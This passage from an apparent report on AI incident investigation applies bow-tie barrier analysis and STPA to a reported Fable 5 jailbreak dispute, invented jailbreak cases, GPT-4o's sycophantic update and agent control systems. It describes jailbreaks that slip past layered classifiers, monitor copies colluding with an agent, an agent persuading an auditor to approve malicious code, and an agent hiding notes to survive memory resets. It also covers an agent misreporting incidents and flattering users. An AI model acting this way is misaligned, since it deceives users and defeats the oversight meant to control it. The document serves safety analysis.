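The next day the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow, and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal one. At launch, it had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

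Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, went further. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers did not bypass a guardrail, because Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems and then did the ordinary work of people who defend software.

Officials saw the same findings as proof of a national security threat. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified the findings, according to Politico reporting relayed by We Got This Covered. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. The officials' concern was understandable, because Anthropic had itself described models of this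 class as too dangerous for the public. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards.

The government also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

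Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is relevant to how much harm the jailbreak could do, but it does not show whether a barrier failed. A high-level trip that lets petrol overflow has failed even if the yard is empty. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Moussouris describes as a mixture of published flaws and flaws the researchers had planted. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. But if weaker models could find every flaw in the exercise, the exercise could not show whether the technique would also work on harder flaws.

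Investigators need to know what standard the classifiers had to meet before they can assign them a state. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and says that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only within this margin. If so, the classifiers missed something they were set to block, but not something they existed to prevent. The standard depends on their purpose rather than their settings, so finding the known flaws would not count as a failure.

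The exploit code is harder to excuse, because the list Anthropic published in July of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop includes developing exploits. By that standard, the classifiers appear to have failed once, however easily other models could have written the same code. But the list came out after the incident, so investigators would need the standard in force on 9 June. They would also need Amazon's report, which only one outside expert, Moussouris, appeared to have read.

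The suspension is weak evidence about the safeguards. Albergotti reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it should not replace the classifiers' general failure rate. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

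Investigators should also name the barrier whenever they write that someone "bypassed" the safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher's separate claim to have broken through the model's controls. Anthropic answered that the technique did not bypass its classifiers. Both statements could be true if the model failed to refuse a request that the classifiers were never meant to block.

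### Anthropic's severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up four scores:

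- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

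If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today attackers can find Log4Shell with any security scanner, so a jailbreak that produced the same model behaviour would rate CJS-0.

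Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in it. Rating jailbreaks this way is reasonable for deciding which ones need an urgent response, but it would be a poor way to measure a barrier. Suppose a classifier misses five exploit requests in June, and in December a competitor releases a model that answers all five. The severity of those misses drops to zero, so a company that counted only severe misses would record an improvement even though the classifier is no better.

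An incident report should therefore give the barrier's state and the jailbreak's severity separately. It should also date the severity rating, which can rise or fall over time. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it would get the full score if someone published it.

Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest in writing the draft, because it had just been in a dispute in which its main argument was that the capability gain was small. Amazon's involvement helps, but an investigator outside these companies should choose the comparison tools and test them on the same task.

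### Tracing an invented jailbreak

In this invented case, a company offers an AI assistant to the public. The top event is "a malicious user obtains usable help", and the consequence is that an attacker shuts down a hospital's computers. On Monday at 14:02, a user with a new account disguises a request for help breaking into the hospital's network. The user needs eight answers to plan the attack and has three of them by Tuesday morning.

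| Layer | What the records show | State | Part of the safety case affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | It gave all three requests scores below 0.25, against a threshold of 0.50 | Failed | It catches 95% of forbidden requests |
| The model's refusal | The model answered all three requests in full | Failed | The model refuses 90% of forbidden requests |
| Output classifier | Two weeks earlier, a manager had switched it off for programming questions because it blocked too many harmless answers | Removed on purpose | All layers are running for every user |
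| Account monitoring | It suspends an account after three flags from the classifiers in one day, and it received none | Insufficient | It covers users who make repeated attempts |
| Later review | A second model, which reads every conversation within 24 hours, flagged this one on Tuesday at 11:30, and staff closed the account | Insufficient for the first three answers, held for the other five | It limits the help an attacker gets to one day's answers |

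Account monitoring worked as designed, but the company had counted it as a separate layer when it depended on flags from the two classifiers. It can stop a user who triggers the classifiers repeatedly. An attacker who gets past both raises no flags, so monitoring adds almost nothing against the user in this case.

Reviewing an answer later can't take it back from an attacker who already has it, so whether a one-day limit is good enough depends on what an attacker can do with three of the eight answers. If those three were enough to shut down one ward's computers, the standard for review was too weak, even though the review met it.

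### Sixty full passes instead of five

The company switches the output classifier back on for everyone. Over the next month, its reviewers identify 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and engineers later replay all of them with one layer switched on at a time. To test the output classifier alone, they use a version of the model that does not refuse. The model's refusal fails in 10% of attempts, the input classifier in 5% and the output classifier in 10%, matching the rates in the safety case.

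If the three layers fail independently, the expected number of attempts that pass all of them is:

*10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5*

The reviewers find 60. If the average were five, a month with 12 or more would come up only about once in 200 months, and a month with 60 would almost never happen by chance. Each layer's own rate is correct, but users get through all the layers 12 times as often as the company expected.

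The input classifier missed 500 attempts. If the layers' failures had been independent, the other two layers would have stopped 99% of those. They actually stopped 440, or 88%. In the worst case, the same attempts would have defeated every layer, and all 500 would have passed.

The layers may share a weakness, for example because the company trained them on the same examples. But the company should check several other explanations before retraining anything.

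One possible explanation is that some attackers are much better than others. Suppose 200 of the attempts came from skilled attackers, who got past the refusal 70% of the time, the input classifier 60% and the output classifier 70%. About 59 of those attempts would pass all three layers. The other 9,800 attempts would add about three more if the layers failed against them just rarely enough to keep the overall failure rates at 10%, 5% and 10%. The total is 62, close to what the reviewers found, even though the layers fail independently within each group. The company would still have to withdraw its claim of independence for attempts as a whole. However, giving the two classifiers different training examples might achieve little, because every layer is weak against skilled attackers.

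Both classifiers may also have gone down at the same time. If they depended on one server that was down for 40 hours that month, the model's refusal would have been the only safeguard during the outage. About 55 attempts would have passed in those hours, and about five in the rest of the month. The replay would not reveal this, because engineers measured the classifiers while they were running. An outage of the output classifier alone could not explain the result, because only 50 attempts would have passed even if it had been off all month.

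The result could also come from miscounting. One person may have found a single successful prompt and sent it 56 times, in which case the company has five different jailbreaks rather than 60. Or the reviewers may have recognised only some of the failed attempts. If users made 120,000 attempts and the safeguards fail independently, the expected number of full passes is 60.

The company can tell most of these explanations apart by sorting the 60 conversations by time, account and wording. A cluster within 40 hours suggests an outage, and a cluster in a few accounts suggests skilled attackers or repeated prompts. If the conversations are spread across the month and many users but concern the same subject, a shared weakness is more likely.

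### Updating a failure rate with real attempts

Suppose the company had measured the input classifier only in tests before release, where it missed 50 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Reviewers then take a random sample of real conversations and find 40 jailbreak attempts, of which the classifier missed 12. The company has to decide what failure rate to put in its safety case.

Denney and Pai update a barrier's record with Bayesian inference, which starts from an earlier estimate and adjusts it as new evidence arrives. They treat the tests as the starting estimate and add the results from real use. For a failure rate, the updated average is:

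*(failures in tests + failures in use) ÷ (number of tests + number of uses)*

In the taxiing example, the perception failover succeeded in 24 of 32 flight tests and six of ten real operations, or 30 of 42 combined. Including the real operations lowers its integrity only from 75% to 71.4%, because there are about three times as many tests as operations.

The same method gives the classifier a failure rate of 62 out of 1,040, or about 6%, even though it missed 30% of the real attempts. The combined rate stays close to the 5% failure rate in tests because there are 25 times as many tests as real attempts.

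The formula is correct, but Denney and Pai state openly that it assumes the safety case has already shown that the tests represent real use. The new data make it hard to believe that they do. At a failure rate of 5%, the classifier should have missed about two of the 40 attempts, and the chance of it missing 12 or more would be less than one in a million.

The company can also apply Bayesian reasoning to the assumption itself. Suppose it began 99% confident that the tests were representative. If they were, the chance of exactly 12 misses in 40 is about 0.0000008. If they were not, and every real failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the chance is 1 in 41, because every number of misses from 0 to 40 is then equally likely. The result is about 32,000 times more likely if the tests were unrepresentative, so the company's confidence that they were representative should fall from 99%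 to about 0.3%.

So the better conclusion is that the tests did not represent real attempts. For example, the testers may have written everything in English, while many real users wrote in other languages. The company should find out how the tests differ from real attempts and rebuild the tests.

Until then, it can estimate the failure rate from the real attempts alone. If it starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the updated average is 13 out of 42, or 31%, and the true rate probably lies between 18% and 45%. If the company thinks the old tests still have some value, it can include them at a reduced weight. Counting the 1,000 tests as only 20 gives an estimate of 22%. No formula determines the right weight, so the company should state in the safety case the weight it chose and why.

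### Which attempts the company knows about

The 30% figure is trustworthy only because the 40 attempts came from a random sample. Most known jailbreaks are discovered because they worked and somebody noticed, so they aren't representative of all attempts.

Suppose the classifier faced 240 real attempts and missed 12, the 5% the company claimed. Users complained about all 12, so the company has a record of each one. It saved only 28 of the 228 attempts that the classifier blocked. Its files then contain 40 attempts, including 12 misses, the same figures as before, even though the classifier and the tests are both fine.

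The bias can also run the other way, because an attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to complain. If the company noticed only half of the successful attempts but all 28 blocked ones, the true record would be 24 misses in 52 attempts, or 46%.

To estimate how many successes went unnoticed, the company can compare two searches. Suppose complaints reveal 30 successful jailbreaks, a later review reveals 40, and 20 appear in both. Complaints revealed half of the jailbreaks found in the review. If complaints revealed half of all successful jailbreaks, the total is about 60, ten more than the 50 the company knows about. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both could miss a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary conversation, so the true number may be higher.

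The public evidence about Fable 5 has the same limitation. Amazon's report describes a technique that worked, but nobody has published how many attempts by ordinary users failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) points out how quickly someone got past the restriction but gives no failure rate. That speed counts against a claim that nobody could get past it, but Anthropic had not made that claim.

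Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. This should help it find weaknesses sooner. But researchers have little reason to submit attempts that failed, and a rise in reports could just mean that more people were looking.

### Recalculating the risk

A barrier's new failure rate matters for its effect on the risk of harm. To measure this effect, Denney and Pai put the updated figures back into the model behind the bow-tie and divide the new probability of the consequence by the approved probability. They call the result the risk ratio.

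The taxiing example updates the threat rate as well as the barrier's failure rate. Earlier data suggested something hid the runway markings in ten of 200 operations, or 5%. The failover can fail on this path only when the markings are hidden, so four failures in ten operations mean the threat occurred at least four times. The updated threat rate is 14 in 210, or 6.7%, which is a third higher. The barrier's failure rate rises by a seventh, from 25% to 28.6%. Together, the two increases multiply the risk on this path by about 1.52. The published ratio for the aircraft running off the runway is slightly lower, at 1.49, probably because the risk from controller faults has not changed.

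More than half of the increase therefore comes from the threat, not from the barrier, so an AI company should also update its count of jailbreak attempts.

The example also shows how easily tests of a barrier can be miscounted. Denney and Pai count all ten operations as tests of the barrier, but only four as occurrences of the threat that requires it. If the markings were hidden only four times, the other six operations did not test the barrier, and it failed every time it was needed. The risk on this path would then be about 1.8 times the original. If the markings were hidden all ten times, the risk would be about 2.2 times the original. A company using real data would have to record each challenge to the barrier separately.

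Denney and Pai also show why a risk category is too coarse for this purpose. After the first update, the risk of running off the runway is 49% higher but stays in the category "low". They suggest tracking the ratio over time, so engineers can see a steady rise before the category changes.

The AI company can do the same calculation for its 10,000 monthly attempts. With the pooled failure rate of 6%, the expected number of full passes rises from five to six, a risk ratio of 1.2. With the 30% rate found in real use, it rises to 30, a ratio of 6. If reviewers found 60 full passes, that would be twice the number expected at the higher rate. The company would then have to correct the classifier's claimed rate and investigate why the layers fail together.

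## Incidents that do not fit the diagram

Recalculating a risk helps only if the bow-tie shows the right paths. The diagram may omit a threat, show one barrier as two, or describe the safeguards as they were a year ago. Investigators may then assign a state to every box and still analyze the wrong paths.

### A threat nobody drew

A threat is missing from the diagram if investigators know what started the incident but can't find a line for it. In three of Anthropic's four security-test incidents, the agent was working on an exercise it could not complete. A bow-tie whose only threats were a wrong address and hidden instructions would have no line for an unsolvable exercise.

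After checking that the new threat is not just a failed barrier, investigators draw a line for it and mark which existing barriers it crosses. In the diagram for the overnight agent, connection approval and the firewall block all three threats, so they would probably block a fourth. The report filter checks only for hidden instructions and would do nothing about a stuck agent.

Barriers that work whatever the cause are therefore especially valuable. Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that it is impractical to list every risk of a system built on a language model, particularly when attackers adapt to its defences. They recommend robust designs, which do not require engineers to predict exactly how people will use the system.

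A threat missing from the diagram also counts against the safety case, even if every claim about a barrier is true, because the case assumes that the diagram includes all the important threats. Often nobody has written that assumption down. If it is written as "we have considered all threats", one incident refutes it and the company learns little from it. A better claim gives the method and the date, such as "on 3 March, seven staff reviewed each of the agent's tools and found these threats". Investigators can then ask what else that method would miss. If the staff considered only attackers, they may also have missed other threats that don't involve one, such as two agents editing the same file.

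CCPS and EI suggest starting every regular review of a bow-tie by asking whether the threats or working conditions have changed. An AI company should also ask this whenever it replaces the model or gives an agent a new tool.

### Writing a rule after each incident

Software can add a barrier soon after an incident reveals a new path. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that does this for AI agents. Developers write rules describing what counts as an incident, and the agent checks them after each relevant step. If it finds an incident, it limits the damage, repairs what it can and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail rule that blocks similar plans in future.

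In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. It deletes the copy, then writes a rule against plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of risky tasks three times, keeping and improving the guardrail rules between rounds.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
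|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Handles household objects | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough to stop 54 incidents, so a single rule can cover several similar tasks. But because the tasks were the same in every round, the results mainly show that the rules keep the same incidents from happening again. Xiao and colleagues found that a different kind of risk usually needs a new rule. The agent looks only for incidents that the developers have described, so it could miss the effects of a threat nobody had considered.

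AIR did not flag any of 85 harmless tasks as an incident. The study does not separately report how many harmless plans the new guardrail rules blocked. A company would need that figure before letting an agent add rules automatically.

When a language model, rather than the developers, wrote the incident rules, some were too narrow and others too broad. A rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave could miss other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" could cause false alarms. Investigators must also decide how broadly to name a new threat. "The agent cannot find the March invoice" is too narrow, and "the agent behaves unexpectedly" is too broad. "The agent lacks a file and looks for it on other machines" describes a path that barriers can block.

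### Several barriers with one weakness

If barriers fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict, as in the example of the 60 successful jailbreaks, investigators should look for a common cause. They can list what each barrier depends on and check for repeated entries.

| What the barriers share | How they could fail together | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The monitor is a copy of the agent and accepts the same false instruction | Replay the attack past a monitor built on a different model |
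| Training data | Two classifiers learned only from English examples | Send both the same attacks in other languages |
| Vendor | Two filters use the same company's servers, which go offline | Disconnect those servers in a test and see which barriers stop |
| Assumption | Staff switch off classifiers and relax monitoring because they think the network is sealed | Ask each barrier's owner what would change if the network were open |

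*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists the parts of a proposed system for controlling an untrusted AI agent, which has several such dependencies. One monitor is another copy of the agent, and the two might collude. A weaker, trusted model also checks the agent's work, and a second copy of that model rewrites suspicious code, so malicious code that the model can't recognise may get past both copies. A single piece of software passes work to all the monitors and the human auditor, so a fault in it could prevent all of them from seeing the work.

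If the company can remove the shared weakness, it can keep the barriers as separate boxes and draw the weakness as a degradation factor under each until it is fixed. Otherwise, it should draw a single barrier. In either case, the barriers were not independent at the time of the incident.

Gutfraind and Bier suggest checking a model's inputs and outputs with several different kinds of filter. Buying the filters from different vendors may not be enough, because the vendors could have built them from the same open model.

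### A model that is both threat and barrier

A model's restraint is a doubtful barrier against its own actions, because it is not independent of the threat. If an agent decides by itself to attack another company's server, one flaw in its training may have both caused the attack and weakened the restraint.

Counting this restraint as another layer can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent that has completed its safety training tries to upload private code in one task out of 1,000, and a firewall blocks 99% of the attempts. The expected rate is one leak in 100,000 tasks. The developer then lowers the estimate to one in a million because the model refused 90% of harmful uploads in tests. This counts the model's refusals twice, because the rate of one attempt in 1,000 tasks already reflects them.

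This is another reason to leave the training off the bow-tie, as in the overnight agent's diagram. Investigators should still record whether the model's restraint worked, as in Anthropic's incidents, because the developer may have relied on it.

An agent can also weaken barriers outside itself. In one of Mylius's scenarios, it persuades the human auditor to approve malicious code. In another, it hides notes in ordinary files to recover information after software resets its memory. Older diagrams did not need to cover this because a hazard such as petrol cannot persuade an operator to ignore an alarm. For each barrier around an agent, investigators should ask what the agent can write that the barrier will read, and which settings and logs the agent can change. For example, Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's written claims that its surroundings were simulated.

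AIR has a similar weakness, because the agent that causes an incident also decides whether one has occurred and writes the rule against the next one. This may work for careless mistakes, but an agent trying to cause harm could report that nothing had happened. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest that the agent pass low-confidence cases to a person or another check. That would not help here, because the agent also reports its own confidence. A separate model or a person should judge at least a sample of the cases the agent reports as harmless.

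### Barriers that weaken gradually

In other incidents, the diagram was right when engineers drew it, but the barriers had changed by the time of the incident. One sign is that the settings that day differ from those in the safety case, although nobody remembers deciding to accept more risk.

This is the practical drift in the taxiing example, where people overlook relaxed barriers because no accident has followed. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is riskier but not always unsafe. They also stress that people are making a trade-off, not trying to undermine safety, so an investigator who looks only for a rule-breaker may not find one.

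A year without a successful attack provides little reassurance that barriers are still working well. In an invented example, a company faces 600 attacks a year and has three independent barriers that each miss 5% of them, so it should expect 0.075 successful attacks a year, or about one every 13 years. Over several months, staff relax all three barriers to reduce false alarms, and each now misses 10%. The expected number of successful attacks rises eightfold to 0.6 a year, but the company still has a 55% chance of getting through the next year without one.

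To find drift, investigators should list every change to a threshold, permission or exception since the company approved the safety case. They should assign each barrier's state using the standard in force on the day of the incident, then report separately how that standard compares with the one originally approved.

CCPS and EI recommend asking at each review whether anyone has deactivated a barrier, even temporarily, and whether it is safe to continue in the meantime. They suggest examining a few barriers in depth each time, to cover them all over a period such as a year. A cycle that long is too slow for a classifier whose threshold changes every week.

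A barrier can also become inadequate without changing. The UK AI Security Institute kept allowing internet access in its tests while the models became more capable. A history of settings would not show this, so investigators should also compare the current model with the one the safety case describes.

### Harm without a clear top event

Some harm builds up across many conversations, with no moment when someone obviously loses control. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

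Exceeding a measured limit is a better top event than a single flattering answer, because a model can be too agreeable in one conversation without a wider problem. Suppose testers write 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes something reckless. The old model encourages the user in 40 of them, the company sets a limit of 60, and the updated model encourages the user in 150. The top event could then be "the company serves a model that exceeds the limit". The release checks are meant to prevent this, and restoring the old model limits the harm.

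The bow-tie should show the combined update as one threat, because a threat must be enough to cause the top event by itself. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ezell and colleagues classify the training changes as a system factor and note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

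The table uses OpenAI's account to show what each check contributed.

| Check or response | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had research on related problems, but no such test in its release process | Apparently never planned |
| Offline evaluations | The results generally looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough | Insufficient |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model, but the trial did not measure sycophancy in enough detail | Insufficient |
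| Safety evaluations | They could block a release, but mostly covered harm by malicious users | Insufficient (inferred) |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway | Overruled |
| Return to the old model | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours | Held for later conversations, insufficient for earlier ones |

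OpenAI's published principles for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test to enforce that standard. The missing test is not strictly an absent barrier, because OpenAI does not mention an earlier plan to include one.

The tests and the experts' opinions were all part of one barrier, the release check. Some experts partly detected the problem, but managers overruled them. The state of the whole barrier depends on what OpenAI's rules required. If a rule had required OpenAI to delay a release whenever testers had doubts, ignoring it would count as removing the barrier on purpose. OpenAI describes no such rule, so the release check was probably insufficient. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement.

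The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts (Willison, 2025). That criticism is fair, but the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. Investigators would need that figure to judge how well a testers' veto would work.

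### The systems-theory objection

The GPT-4o update caused harm through a combination of changes that each seemed useful. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that traditional methods, including bow-ties, do not handle such cases well because they treat accidents as chains of failures. In complex systems that rely on software, the parts can all work as designed and still cause an accident together.

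Leveson's alternative is STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a management team, gives commands based on its picture of the system. Feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller may give a dangerous command even if no component has failed.

Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the catalyst and the ethylbenzene could not react, because tests had once shown this. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. The reaction produced gas, and the pressure rose. An automatic system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where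 the plant burned waste gas, but this also trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

The operators had increased the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no display of how quickly the temperature was rising and regarded the alarms as normal during a restart, so calling the cause "operator error" would explain very little.

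Barrier analysis can describe part of this accident. The pressure relief worked as designed but could not handle the demand, so it counts as insufficient. The automatic closure is harder to classify because it kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also made the explosion more likely. None of the six barrier states covers a safeguard that contributes to the harm. An AI monitor could also contribute to harm if it halted an agent partway through moving customer records, when the agent had deleted the originals but not yet saved the copies. Investigators can mark such a barrier "held" on the path it protected and draw its action as a threat or degradation factor on the path it made worse.

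### What STPA found in an AI system

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method based on STAMP for finding dangers in advance. Mylius applied it to an AI agent that does research inside its developer's company and might leak valuable code. The system came from a published sketch of a safety case. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses, including the theft of intellectual property, and 18 hazards.
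2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each command, ask how it could be dangerous if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could lead to each dangerous command, or prevent a correct one from working.

Mylius followed four dangerous situations through to the last step. In one, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting down the agent. Managers want the research finished, the security staff lack the authority to insist, and everyone assumes closer monitoring will be enough. In another, software sends a command to erase the agent's memory, but the command fails because of a bug and nothing checks the result.

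The delayed shutdown resembles what happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff traced an alert to a security test and let the test continue. There is no evidence that commercial pressure influenced that decision, but an investigator would need to ask the on-call team Mylius's questions about authority and beliefs.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, but does not claim that only STPA can find them. The original safety case was a sketch that did not try to cover everything, so finding gaps in it was not a demanding test. Mylius also had no real system to examine, and recommends a small trial inside an AI company. Google's experience suggests that such a trial could take little staff time. Two of its engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in its services. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented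 at least four major incidents.

Leveson developed a related method for investigations called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). It uses the same kind of control diagram, so a company that has completed an STPA can start a CAST investigation sooner.

### The barrier analysts' reply

Barrier analysts think people who raise this objection underestimate the bow-tie. In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, Krishna, McGrath and colleagues argue that the diagram summarises the controls an organisation relies on, whatever mechanism leads to the accident, and does not have to assume a simple chain of causes. Human and organisational problems can appear as degradation factors, and further levels of the diagram can show what supports each control. Analysts can also use methods such as Tripod Beta to look for the underlying causes of a failed barrier.

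Mylius's delayed shutdown would fit on such a diagram. The barrier is "staff detect a leak and shut down the agent", and pressure from research managers is a degradation factor. Giving security staff the authority to act alone would reduce that pressure. Another level could show what might weaken this authority, such as managers punishing people who use it.

The reply is convincing about recording causes but less so about finding them. An engineer can add a failed memory reset to a bow-tie after thinking of it, but the method does not require anyone to go through every command and ask what happens if it fails. Extra levels also make the diagram harder to read, and readability is one of its main advantages. CCPS and EI themselves advise against repeating general management systems, such as training and audits, under every barrier.

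Few studies have directly compared bow-tie analysis with STPA. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) describes applying both to an automated water system for growing plants. The bow-tie produced 22 prevention barriers and seven recovery barriers. STPA produced 204 possible causes and 94 countermeasures, and identified several hazards with no visible connection to the bow-tie's barriers. But staff may find 29 barriers easier to check than 94 countermeasures, and the bow-tie also distinguished preventing an accident from recovering after one.

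Leveson reports a stricter test of STPA by Jamal and colleagues, although it did not include a bow-tie. Two expert teams analysed a fertiliser plant without knowing that it had later had a fire. One used HAZOP, an older method of examining what happens when conditions such as flow or pressure depart from the design. That team recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve function that contributed to the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size, took less than half the time and anticipated the causes of the fire. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson, who created STAMP, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

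### Choosing a method

Barrier analysis is the better starting point when an attack or accident has passed known safeguards and investigators want to know which claims about those safeguards were false. One example is a jailbreak that gets past two classifiers. Barrier analysis is also more practical for a company with hundreds of near misses, because staff can record the same barriers each time and compare their failure rates.

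CAST is more useful than a bow-tie when every barrier met its specification, when a safeguard made the harm worse, or when several people and programs acted on different information. STPA suits a new system whose threats the developer does not yet understand, especially if several agents can command one another.

Investigators can also use the methods together. For OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, barrier analysis shows that monitoring detected the agents but failed at the "decide" step. Investigators could then use CAST to examine what the on-call team knew, who had the authority to stop the test and what information never reached the team. If the team lacked that authority, OpenAI could add the lack of authority to the bow-tie as a degradation factor. It could then write a new safeguard claim, such as "the on-call engineer can stop any test within five minutes without a manager's approval",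 and test it in an unannounced drill.
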